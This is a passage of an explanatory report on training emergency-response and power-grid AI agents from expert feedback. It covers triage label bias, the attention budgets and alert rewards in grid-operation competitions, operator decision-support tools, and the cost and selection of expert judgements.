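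| Decision-maker | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning agent | 88.0% |
| Rule that accepts the image and text classifiers' top answer | 82.0% |
| 19 disaster victims | 65.8% |
| 12 people involved in rescue or relief operations | 65.2% |
| 30 volunteers | 61.3% |
| All 61 participants | 63.3% |

Dcruz and colleagues describe the agent as 38.93% more accurate than the participants, a relative figure that corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points. Most of that gap has little to do with decision-making. The participants saw the raw posts and images without any scores, while the agent instead received confidence scores from classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples. Accepting the top score was already 19 points more accurate than the participants, and reinforcement learning added the other 6.

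Participants also had to guess how the researchers had simplified the labels. Minor damage in a satellite image counted as "major damage", while minor damage to a building in a drone image counted as "no damage". A careful participant who applied one standard to both kinds of image would lose points on one of them. The classifiers had learned both conventions from the training data, whereas participants had a short tutorial.

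Some of the paper's results are also inconsistent with each other. It reports that the agent earned the maximum of 5 points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which would put the average above 4.5 on its scale of −5 to 5, but it gives the average as 1.4. The 88% figure may be right, but it needs checking.

Even a sound comparison would reveal little about how well people teach, because this agent learned from the datasets' labels, not from people answering its questions. People had supplied those labels too. For the social media posts, they were crowdworkers, whose labels Dcruz and colleagues call noisy. The experiment therefore compares individuals with software that has averaged thousands of answers from another group of people.

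Averaging might have helped the participants just as much. They answered wrongly about a third of the time. If their errors were independent and each question had two options, a majority of five would be wrong 21% of the time and a majority of 15 would be wrong 9% of the time, below the agent's 12%. Voting would help much less if many participants misread the damage labels in the same way. Dcruz and colleagues report scores for individuals and groups but not how often people made the same mistake, which someone choosing teachers would most need to know.

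A low score doesn't disqualify a teacher in any case. The airport volunteers' corrections improved an agent that already played better than they did.

### Outcomes, different raters and audits

Patient outcomes are the most obvious alternative to biased judgements as training data, but they also depend on what staff did. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a test result exists only if someone ordered the test, so the data contain nothing about patients whom everyone dismissed. Good care also hides how urgently patients needed it. Suppose nurses recognise 80 of 100 patients with sepsis by their low blood pressure and treat them at once, and 4 of them die. The other 20 have normal blood pressure and wait, and 6 die. An agent trained on deaths would learn that sepsis is less dangerous in patients with low blood pressure, because 5% of them died, compared with 30% of the others.

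Using outcomes can also reintroduce the original bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a programme that used patients' healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the programme could put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. An agent that used tranexamic acid treatment as evidence of serious bleeding would similarly underestimate serious bleeding in women.

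Recruiting different kinds of raters helps if their blind spots differ. In the simulation, once half of the experts judged women fairly, the method detected the disagreement and used outcomes instead. In a simple vote, three raters who share a blind spot will always outvote two who see the problem. It's also hard to know which differences between raters matter. In the disaster study, victims, volunteers and relief workers scored within five points of one another. People who learned the same protocol from the same handbook may share its gaps, whatever their background.

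An audit by group compares how often the agent gives priority to, for example, women and men. The comparison is practical because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but its result is ambiguous, since the groups' needs may differ. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured how far the gap between women's and men's priority rates moved against women when they switched from outcomes to mixed labels. When all the experts shared the bias, the gap moved by 59 percentage points, an obvious warning. But it also moved by 10 to 21 points in the three cases where the mixed labels did not reduce overall accuracy, so an auditor who saw a shift of 15 points could not tell whether something was wrong.

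Audits also miss any group that nobody thought to check. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) examined behavioural health visits. Under-triage rates were almost the same for Hispanic, Black and White children, at 8.1%, 8.3% and 8.5%. But when the researchers divided the visits by language, they found that staff had under-triaged 10.4% of the children who preferred Spanish, compared with 8.3% of those who preferred English.

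A developer can test an agent more directly by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex or race. Nurses could answer the same pairs before the developer trains an agent on their judgements. Any consistent difference within pairs would be hard to defend, but the test can miss bias that works through other details. Low falls injure more women than men, and an agent that has learned to take such falls lightly would still treat both patients in every pair alike.

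## Power-grid failures: putting a price on the operator's attention

Triage agents learn from experts partly because a patient's record may never show what the right decision was. A power-grid simulator can calculate from physics whether a decision would have kept the power on, so an agent can train for grid emergencies without expert feedback. The agent still has to work alongside operators, who have little attention to spare in a crisis. A 2021 competition treated that attention as a limited resource the agent had to manage.

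### How one lost line can cause a blackout

Grid operators cannot send electricity down a chosen line. When a line goes out of service, the power it carried moves to the remaining lines and may overload them, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. An overloaded line heats up and can sag dangerously close to the ground.

Suppose three lines supply a city, each carrying 70 megawatts. Two of them can carry up to 100 megawatts and the third 110. A storm brings down one of the weaker lines, so the other two now carry 105 megawatts each, which overloads the remaining weaker line by 5%. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulator in which a line with a small overload disconnects after 10 minutes, and one above 150%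 of its limit disconnects at once. If nobody acts within 10 minutes, the weaker line disconnects and the last line has to carry all 210 megawatts. That is 191% of its limit, so it disconnects too and the city loses power.

An operator can reduce the load on a power line by paying power stations to change their output. This is called *redispatch*, and it is expensive. Changing how lines connect inside a substation costs almost nothing, but the competition's grid of 36 substations had more than 70,000 discrete actions of this kind. Operators choose emergency actions based on long experience or from a library of prepared cases, according to *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022).

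### Why operators stay in charge

Subramanian and colleagues, some of whom worked for the Dutch and French grid companies, argued that responsibility for critical infrastructure should not pass to an algorithm. They also thought that no agent would be dependable enough for the foreseeable future. Their agent kept a small simulated grid running in 965 of 1,000 week-long scenarios, but they ran each scenario at least 14 times and counted it as a success if any run lasted the week. That is a fair test of an agent whose suggestions an operator checks first, but not of one in sole charge, which would get only one attempt.

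Agents have improved since then, but humans are still expected to keep control. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that operators must be able to audit an agent's recommendations before anyone relies on them in high-stakes use.

### A budget for warnings

If an operator has to step in when the agent can't handle a situation, the agent needs to warn them in advance. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested this. The competition was part of a series started by RTE, the French grid company, and attracted 100 participants.

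Each agent ran the grid for up to 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. An opponent program disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. A week ended early if any customers lost power. Operating costs made up 70% of the final score, and warnings the other 30%.

An agent could raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions, and it had to name one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm drew on an *attention budget*, $\alpha$:

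$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, enough for one alarm every 16 hours. It never exceeds 3, and an agent with less than 1 left cannot raise an alarm.

A week without a blackout earned 100 points for attention, however many alarms the agent had raised. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points. To be valid, an alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. A later one would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and Marot and colleagues considered an earlier one too unselective. A valid alarm sent $m$ minutes ahead scored

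$$S = 100\left[1 - \left(\frac{m-35}{25}\right)^2\right] \times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. An alarm 40 minutes ahead therefore earned 96 points for the right area and 64 for a wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it reports fit the squared version.)

False alarms lowered an agent's score only indirectly, by using up the operator attention it needed for later warnings.

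### Three warnings in one day

Suppose an agent starts the morning with a full budget. It raises three alarms during the day and solves the problem by itself after each one.

| Time | Event | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | First alarm | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 14:00 | Second alarm | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 18:00 | Third alarm | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 20:55 | The agent can't find a way to prevent a blackout | 0.93 | No alarm possible |
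| 21:30 | Blackout | | |

The 18:00 alarm came three and a half hours before the blackout, far too early to count, so the agent loses 200 points. If it had not raised the 06:00 alarm, it would have had 1.43 left at 20:55, exactly 35 minutes before the blackout. An alarm then would have earned 100 points, or about 67 if it named the wrong area. The needless 06:00 alarm therefore lowered the agent's score by roughly 300 points.

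### How the best entries decided when to warn

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Attention score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks that ended in a blackout | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 | 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with less than 1 in the budget | 1.5% | 10% |

The top two agents kept the grid running equally often, and most of the gap in their attention scores came from their alarms. The winner used a neural network to predict how each action would change the load on the lines, then searched for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the most promising ones. It raised an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. The runner-up looked for effective actions one step at a time. Its alarms depended partly on simple rules, such as whether a line was overloaded or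 out of service, and partly on a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be. The third-placed agent also searched ahead, and van der Sar and colleagues note that this helped it spot critical situations early.

For the winner, "low confidence" therefore meant that it had looked for a solution and found none. This avoids alarms about problems the agent can solve, but the search did not allow for surprises such as the loss of another line. In three of its eight blackouts, the winner's best alarm came only 10 minutes before the blackout, too late to count.

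Most of the alarms would have interrupted an operator without a blackout following. At 0.63 a day, the winner raised roughly 80 alarms in the 132 days it kept the grid running, and it gave valid notice of five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been sensible, since the agent could have averted a real danger after raising them. Judging by the points awarded, only one of the two agents' nine best valid alarms named the right area, whereas guessing would get three right on average.

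Even the agents' good timing was partly luck. In two of the weeks, both agents' last alarm came at about the right moment because they then had no budget left for another. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

They also tested whether simple rules could produce good alarms. One rule raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when added to an agent that never acted, but in only 10 when added to an agent that actively solved problems. An improved rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, which raised the figures to 21 and 13. The passive agent's failures were easy to foresee because it did nothing to stop an overload from causing a blackout. A capable agent's failures are harder to predict because they happen only when its attempts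 to fix a problem don't work.

### A fixed price for each alert

The 2023 competition replaced the alarms with *alerts* about specific lines. Before an attack, the agent could warn that it would not cope with losing a particular line. Grid2Op (2023), the simulator's scoring code, combined these alerts with operating costs and the use of renewable energy into a score.

Grid2Op also includes a reward for training agents to send alerts, which it works out after each attack:

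| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had sent an alert | −1 | +2 |
| The agent had not sent an alert | +1 | −10 |

These numbers imply how sure an agent should be before it disturbs anyone. If the chance of a blackout after losing the line is $p$, an alert earns $2p - (1-p)$ on average and silence earns $(1-p) - 10p$. The alert is the better choice when

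$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{7}$$

So an agent should send an alert if it sees more than a 14% chance of a blackout. At that threshold, six alerts in seven would be needless. If grid operators found this intolerable, the designers could raise the penalty for a needless alert from 1 to 5, which would move the threshold to one in three. Unlike the budget, this reward doesn't penalize a second alert in an hour more than the first, and an alert carries no penalty if no attack follows.

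### What the budget leaves out

The human contribution to the warnings was a set of numbers representing the burden of disturbing an expert. Nobody demonstrated anything to the competition's agents, corrected them or rated them. Grid2Op also offers a training reward for alarms, but the best two entries relied heavily on hand-written rules, so the budget probably influenced the designers as much as the agents' training.

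Even so, the budget treats scarce attention more clearly than the wildfire, search or triage experiments do. Those experiments mostly measured people's effort afterwards or fixed the number of questions in advance. Here the operator's remaining attention is part of the state, like a drone's battery charge, so the agent has to weigh raising an alarm now against one it may need later.

The operator in this model never answers an alarm, and the simulated blackout goes ahead anyway. A real operator might reply that a repair crew will reconnect the line in ten minutes, or that the agent has misjudged the danger. The agent could learn from either reply, but the competition has no way to record one.

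The organisers also chose the size of the budget without measuring how many alarms an operator can handle. They describe the ideal notice of 35 minutes as adjustable. The budget recovers at the same rate on a quiet night and in a storm, although during a storm the agent has more reasons to warn and the operator has less time to listen. Nor does the budget account for other demands on the operator's attention. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based on observation at TenneT, the Dutch and German grid company, describes operators who must piece together information from many separate systems.

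Finally, the formula by Marot and colleagues gives every alarm the same cost, whether or not it was useful. They discuss how irrelevant warnings erode an operator's trust, but the formula doesn't include this. An experiment could replace the assumed numbers with measured ones by varying the number and accuracy of alarms and recording how quickly and how well operators respond.

### Rules and safety limits from operators

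Operators can contribute their knowledge of common practice as well as their tolerance for interruptions. For *RL2Grid*, a set of standard tests for grid agents, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid companies to turn that practice into rules. Their co-authors include staff of RTE, Germany's 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO.

Under the *idle* rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. Under the *recovery* rule, it uses such calm periods to return the grid, one substation at a time, to its original layout, which operators prefer. Both rules also draw on earlier competition entries. The table shows the average share of a month that an agent kept the grid running. The agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and could choose from 50 switching actions.

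| Simulated grid | No rules | Idle rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with unexpected line losses | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, with planned maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with unexpected line losses and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rules helped on every grid, even though the agents that used them completed fewer training steps in the same 48 hours. With the rules, an agent doesn't have to learn that a healthy grid needs no attention. Some of the benefit requires no learning, since leaving the grid alone was enough in 297 of Subramanian and colleagues' 1,000 weeks. On the larger grids, even the best of these results amounts to less than nine days of a month.

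The benchmark's *safety limits* come from the failures that operators most need to avoid. One limit forbids any unmet demand or any part of the grid becoming cut off. Another restricts the number of line overloads and forced disconnections over a whole run. A common way to train with such a limit is to maximise

$$J - \lambda\,(C - \tau)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $C$ is the expected number of violations and $\tau$ is the number allowed. Training raises the penalty $\lambda$ while violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. An operator therefore only has to state what is acceptable, and doesn't have to put a price on each overload.

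In practice, the limits made learning much harder. Agents trained with the limits failed to control even the smallest grid and had worse overloads than agents trained without them. Marchesini and colleagues suspect the agents were struggling to learn the task at all. They leave learning from operators' feedback to future work.

Expertise can also guide the choice of training data. Subramanian and colleagues trained their agent on a single week, which they chose because it had the worst overload of all 1,000 weeks. Other choices could lead to drastically lower success rates.

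### Suggestions that operators choose from

An agent can also propose several actions and leave the decision to the operator. The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) produces suggestions in less than a second and shows their likely effects.

Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, added a parameter that sets how strongly the agent prefers switching to redispatch. They tested it on simulated days with overloads. At 0.25, the plans used 96% as much redispatch as plans without switching. At 0.5, they used 20% as much, but needed 57% as many switching operations as a plan based on switching alone. Because the change is so sharp, an operator can't easily predict what a setting will do and needs to compare the resulting plans. The parameter resembles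 a medic's measured priorities, except that the operator sets it directly and the agent learns nothing from the choice.

Real operators already use a tool that offers alternatives. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes TenneT's GridOptions as the first decision-support tool for switching actions used in control rooms. GridOptions finds plans by mathematical optimisation, not reinforcement learning. It deals with overloads forecast for the next 24 hours, so operators have more time than they would after a sudden failure.

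All eight senior operators who used the tool took part in a study by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

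Nobody failed a task, although four operators needed some help. The workload score is less impressive because the researchers had picked two of the three people for their excellent results in the first session. The tasks involved no emergency and no bad advice, so the study can't show whether operators would notice a poor suggestion under pressure. Moderate trust may even help them notice one, since Viebahn and colleagues expect people with less trust to check the AI more.

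A later design study at TenneT, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), looked at what operators would need during a sudden outage. Koster and colleagues held two sessions in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. Forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, but less time is left to act. In the proposed design for an outage, the operator first narrows the problem, for example to one region and plans that take less than five minutes. The AI then searches within those limits, and the operator picks a plan. This would use the operator's knowledge when it matters most, but Koster and colleagues report no measurements of how well it works.

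AI4REALNET, a European research project, is preparing broader tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes its methods for measuring operators' workload and trust. The project planned to integrate its software at RTE in April 2026, according to a presentation by AI4REALNET (2026). It has also released its grid assistant, AINETUS, for anyone to use, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*.

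GridOptions still gives operators advice without receiving any back. Each time an operator picks one plan out of four, the choice carries up to 2 bits of information about what that operator values, and recording it would take none of the operator's time. A reward model could learn from these records much as it learns from choices between two search flights. But the records would need careful interpretation, since an operator may pick a plan because it is familiar. Viebahn and colleagues saw operators skip the drawing of the switching actions because they already knew those actions.

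## What expert time adds up to, and how it is reduced

Recording a plan that a grid operator picks anyway takes no extra time from the operator, but most other feedback takes time that someone has to pay for.

### What 1,000 comparisons cost

The cost of collecting judgements for an agent is roughly

$$C = \frac{N\,t\,R}{60}\,w + F$$

$N$ is the number of judgements, $t$ the minutes each one takes, $R$ the number of people who make each judgement, and $w$ their hourly pay. $F$ covers recruiting and training those people and building the simulator and the interface they use.

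Suppose a developer wants 1,000 comparisons between search plans. Each comparison takes a person one minute, and three people make each one so that the majority can correct one person's mistake. The total is 1,000 × 1 × 3 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. The table shows what those hours cost at US median pay for May 2025. The pay figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), except the one for dispatchers, which comes from the agency's *Public Safety Telecommunicators*. The last column shows the cost of 1,000 five-minute demonstrations, each by one person.

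| Occupation | Hourly pay | 1,000 comparisons (50 hours) | 1,000 demonstrations (83 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | $25.50 | $1,275 | $2,125 |
| Firefighter | $28.50 | $1,425 | $2,375 |
| Paramedic | $29.13 | $1,457 | $2,428 |
| Fire officer (first-line supervisor) | $44.96 | $2,248 | $3,747 |
| Registered nurse | $46.90 | $2,345 | $3,908 |
| Emergency physician | $161.32 | $8,066 | $13,443 |

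The pay figures exclude overtime, extra pay for night shifts and the employer's cost of benefits. If paramedics did the comparisons on overtime at one and a half times their normal rate, the 50 hours would cost $2,185.

The time each judgement takes matters as much as the number of judgements. In the 2017 experiments, people who compared one- or two-second clips needed three to five seconds for each comparison. At four seconds each, 3,000 comparisons take 3 hours and 20 minutes, which costs $97 at a paramedic's pay. But a two-second clip is too short to show whether a plan for searching a building is good.

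For the price of the 1,000 comparisons, the developer could buy 600 five-minute demonstrations, of which about 384 would be usable at the airport volunteers' success rate of 64%. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe the choice between forms of guidance as a trade-off between the information the agent receives and the effort the person makes. They add that demonstrating takes skill that a trainer may not have, so a developer can often recruit judges from a larger group than demonstrators.

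The fixed costs can easily exceed the pay. If they come to $20,000, the paramedics' pay is only 7% of the total, and a second thousand comparisons would raise the total by another 7%. Recruiting is one of the fixed costs, and money spent on it can be wasted if most of the volunteers drop out, as they did at the airport.

### Shifts left uncovered

While experts compare search plans, they are away from the phones or the ambulance, and many services have nobody to fill in. EMS1 (2025) reported a 2025 survey in which 74% of 911 centres had open positions, down from 82% a year earlier, and burnout had overtaken staffing as the top concern. The problem extends beyond call centres. EMS1's *Survey finds public safety agencies face readiness gaps* (2026) reported in September that staffing was still a key challenge for the 915 public safety professionals in another survey.

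The best figures on vacancies are older. The International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *Results of a Nationwide 911 Staffing Survey* (2023) put the average vacancy rate at about 25% for 2019 to 2022. According to *Survey More Than Half of 911 Centers Face Staffing Crisis* (2023), an account of the same survey, 271 of the 774 centres had at least 30% of their posts empty, and 13 of those had at least 70% empty. Fortune's *Why is America's 911 system still running on decades-old infrastructure* (2025) also gave a rate of around 25%, but it may be repeating the earlier figure.

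Suppose a centre keeps four desks staffed around the clock, which takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 full-time people. If four of those posts are empty, the other 13 people supply 520 hours and overtime has to cover the other 152. If the staff also spent 50 hours on comparisons in one week, overtime would rise by a third. If 50 centres each gave one hour instead, hardly anyone would notice, but the developer would have to recruit and train many more people.

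Experts could also answer questions during quiet parts of a shift. Some paramedics work 12, 18 or 24 hours at a time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *EMTs and Paramedics*, and may spend part of that time waiting for calls. Using this time would add nothing to the wage bill, but answers given in the twentieth hour of a shift may contain more mistakes. The questions also have to be short, because an urgent call would interrupt the work.

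### Human input in the earlier experiments

The table lists what people contributed to the experiments in the earlier sections. Each total is the number of people multiplied by the length of their sessions.

| Experiment | People | What they gave | Total time | Emergency professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire robot team | 55 volunteers | Six rounds of play each | 55–69 hours | None mentioned |
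| Airport drones | 11 volunteers who finished | 1,000 winning episodes, half demonstrated and half corrected | 11–15 hours planned, actual total not reported | No, though defence specialists advised on the simulator |
| Earthquake drones | About 20 volunteers | Preferred ranges for four settings, and 30 test samples | Not reported | None mentioned |
| Search games with live ratings | 50 adults | Continuous ratings | About 17 hours for the two searches | Not recruited as such |
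| Crate-sorting workshop | 44 people recruited at a research institute | About 310 thumbs-up or thumbs-down answers | Up to 11 hours | No |
| First studies of medics' trust | 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics in the first | About 6 or 12 questions per attribute, depending on the study | Not reported | Yes |
| Larger study of medics' trust | 64 military medical participants | Answers on four attributes, number not reported | Not reported | Yes |
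| Learning from triage decisions | None (20 simulated experts) | Simulated decisions | None | No |
| Power-grid warnings | The competition's organisers | The size of the attention budget | Not reported | No measurements of operators |

These times exclude recruiting, running the sessions and building the simulators, so they cover only part of the cost in the formula. The airport total is also too low if some volunteers played extra episodes to reach 1,000 wins.

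At a fire officer's median pay, the wildfire sessions would have cost about $2,500 to $3,100, so pay alone probably doesn't explain the apparent lack of firefighters in that study. Finding 55 firefighters who could leave work for an hour or more would have been much harder than advertising on a campus.

### Choosing the most informative question

Some expert answers are nearly useless because the reward model can already predict them. To avoid collecting these, a developer can train several reward models on the same answers, each from different random starting weights. The program then shows the expert the pairs of flights for which the models' predictions differ.

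Suppose there are two reward models and two possible questions. In one question, flight A finds the victim and flight B crashes into a wall. The models predict that the operator will choose A with probabilities of 97% and 99%. The other question compares a fast pass over a collapsed school with a slow one. One model gives the fast pass a 90% chance of being chosen, and the other gives it 10%. If either model is equally likely to be right, the expected information from an answer is

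$$I = H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(p_1) + H(p_2)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer in bits, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two predictions, and $\bar p$ is their average. The crash question yields 0.141 − 0.138, or about 0.004 bits. The school question yields 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits, which is well over a hundred times as much.

A pair scores zero when both models predict 50%, because the operator's answer, though uncertain, can't show which model is right.

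Hejna and Sadigh measure disagreement more simply, as the standard deviation of the predictions. In the example, this is 0.01 for the crash and 0.40 for the school, so the program would make the same choice.

In practice, the savings can be much smaller. Hejna and Sadigh write that earlier selection methods, which relied on simple reward models, were not significantly more efficient than picking questions at random. Informative questions can also take longer to answer, because the two clips are often hard to tell apart. If careful selection halves the number of questions but doubles the time for each, the total is still 3,000 minutes (500 × 2 × 3).

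Selection can also miss the most important questions. If none of the practice flights included a gas leak, the reward models may all ignore gas and give similar scores to a flight that goes straight through it, so the program has no basis for selecting that flight for expert review. Picking some questions at random helps a little, but only if gas leaks occur in the simulator, so experts should be able to propose their own questions.

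### Advice on a small part of the problem

An expert can also comment on a few important points before training starts. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, evaluated how much such advice helps at different levels of certainty. They developed their method for software engineering but tested it on a navigation task in which a vehicle crosses a frozen lake. The lake is a 12-by-12 grid, and 20% of its squares are holes. The vehicle earns 1 point for reaching the far corner and nothing for falling into a hole.

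The adviser rates individual squares from −2 (harmful) to +2 (helpful). The program turns each rating into three numbers that add up to 1: the belief $b$ that the square is good, the disbelief $d$, and the uncertainty $u$. A rating of −2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, for example, gives a belief of 0 and a disbelief of 0.5. If the policy would move onto the square with probability $p$, the formula for combining the two simplifies to

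$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1 - p\,d - (1-p)\,b}$$

The program then rescales the probabilities of all four directions so that they add up to 100%.

An untrained vehicle next to a hole has a 25% chance of driving into it. With the rating above, $p'$ is 0.125 / 0.875 = 0.143, which becomes 16% after rescaling. If the uncertainty is 0.8, the chance only falls to 22%, and if the uncertainty is zero, the vehicle starts training with no chance of entering the hole.

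The table shows how many of 10,000 attempts succeeded, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, the average was 698.

| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of squares | Advice on 5% of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

Ten per cent of the grid is about 14 squares, so at a minute per square the adviser would need about 14 minutes. The advice helped a lot for so little time. But when the uncertainty was 0.6 or more, the improvement over no advice was no longer statistically significant. The averages were still higher, so the results probably varied a lot between runs.

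One of the researchers acted as the adviser and could see the whole map. The researchers varied the uncertainty as an experimental setting instead of measuring the adviser's doubts. The results therefore show the effect of giving less weight to advice that is presumably correct, but provide little evidence about wrong advice. If an expert marks a safe square as a hole with complete certainty, the vehicle starts with no chance of entering it, which could block the best route. The lake also stayed the same throughout, whereas advice about one damaged building may not apply to the next.

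### One demonstration instead of a supervisor

Corrections usually require someone to watch the robot throughout its training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, a method for training real robot arms by reinforcement learning that replaces that person with rules that use a single demonstration.

During each attempt, the program compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstrated path, and this section moves forward as the attempt continues. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the section, the program steers it there, unless that would mean going back. If the arm gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the program moves it to a safe point on the path and replays the next part of the demonstration. The interventions stop permanently once the arm completes an attempt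 with fewer than ten interventions.

Liu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL, in which a person supervises and corrects the arm. The table shows how many minutes of training each method needed before the arm succeeded in all 50 test attempts.

| Task | AutoSERL | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
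| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL was at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks, even though HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations. The arm also learned to insert the power plug in 54 steps after an inefficient demonstration that took 99.

The supervised training took 237 minutes in total, which would cost only about $115 at a paramedic's pay. Saving that time would matter more for an agent that needs weeks of training. AutoSERL also still needed a person to label each attempt as a success or a failure.

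The method works best when failures are similar and the demonstrated path stays safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single path doesn't give the robot enough information to recover from very different kinds of failure. When they removed the recovery rule but kept the steering, the arm learned less well than with no guidance, because the steering could lead it into positions where it got stuck. This problem could be more serious for a rescue robot. If part of a ceiling falls onto the demonstrated route, a rule that steers the robot back to it sends the robot towards the rubble.

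### Language models as substitute judges

A language model can compare 1,000 pairs of written search plans without taking a dispatcher off shift. Whether it can replace the dispatcher for this task depends on how often its choices match the dispatcher's, and the evidence is mixed.

In the 2025 triage tests, GPT-4o matched high targets far more often than low ones, so an average over both would hide how badly it represents some medics. The personalised language model from the same year did worse with real people than with simulated users. In the 2026 wildfire experiment, language models designed less successful teams than a person did.

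Current models may do better, but none of these experiments measured how often a model and an emergency professional prefer the same behaviour from an agent, which is the figure a developer needs. The target shouldn't be 100%, because professionals don't fully agree with one another. The Swedish results imply that two nurses give the same answer about urgency 73% of the time, so a model that agreed with a typical nurse that often would do as well on this measure as a second nurse.

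A developer can spend less on measuring how often a model agrees with experts by having the experts answer only a sample of the questions. Suppose the model answers all 1,000 questions and three paramedics each answer the same 200, chosen at random. The paramedics' work takes 10 hours and costs $291, compared with 50 hours and $1,457 for all 1,000. If the model matches the paramedics' majority answer on 180 of the 200, its agreement is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

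That result mostly describes ordinary cases. If 1% of the questions concern a building that is about to collapse, the paramedics' sample contains about two of them, and the model could get both wrong without changing the overall figure much. The model has probably also seen few good descriptions of such decisions in its training.

A high score can also hide a bias that the paramedics share with the model's training texts. Like GUIDE's learned rater, the model would then pass the errors it learned from its training data on to the agent. Taking a majority vote among several language models helps only if they make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they learned from much of the same text.

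### When one more expert hour is worth buying

If more expert time only reduces noise, the value of each extra hour falls quickly. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of fire officers prefer a slower, safer search, and the true answer is about half. Asking 60 different officers a one-minute question takes an hour of expert time and gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. A second hour lowers this to 4.6 points. After 50 hours it is 0.91 points, and one more hour lowers it to 0.90.

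Even a large reduction in noise helps only if it could change what the agent does. In the unstable-wall example, the quick and thorough plans score the same when the penalty for each minute a crew spends under the wall is 1 point. If the officers' answers put the penalty between 0.5 and 0.8, the agent chooses the thorough plan across that whole range, so there is no reason to ask for a more exact figure. If they put it between 0.8 and 1.3, another hour of their time could change the decision.

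The value of an extra hour of expert time also depends on how often the agent will use the answer. Suppose the hour lowers the chance of a wrong setting from 20% to 15%, and a wrong setting makes each search two minutes slower. Over 1,000 searches, the hour saves 0.05 × 2 × 1,000 = 100 minutes on average. Over 100 searches it saves only 10, although reaching someone under rubble 10 minutes sooner may still be worth more than an hour of an officer's time on a quiet afternoon. Experts have far less time to spare during a storm, which the grid competition's attention budget did not reflect.

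Collecting more answers from the same group of experts does little to correct a bias they share, so an hour with someone who has different experience may be more useful.

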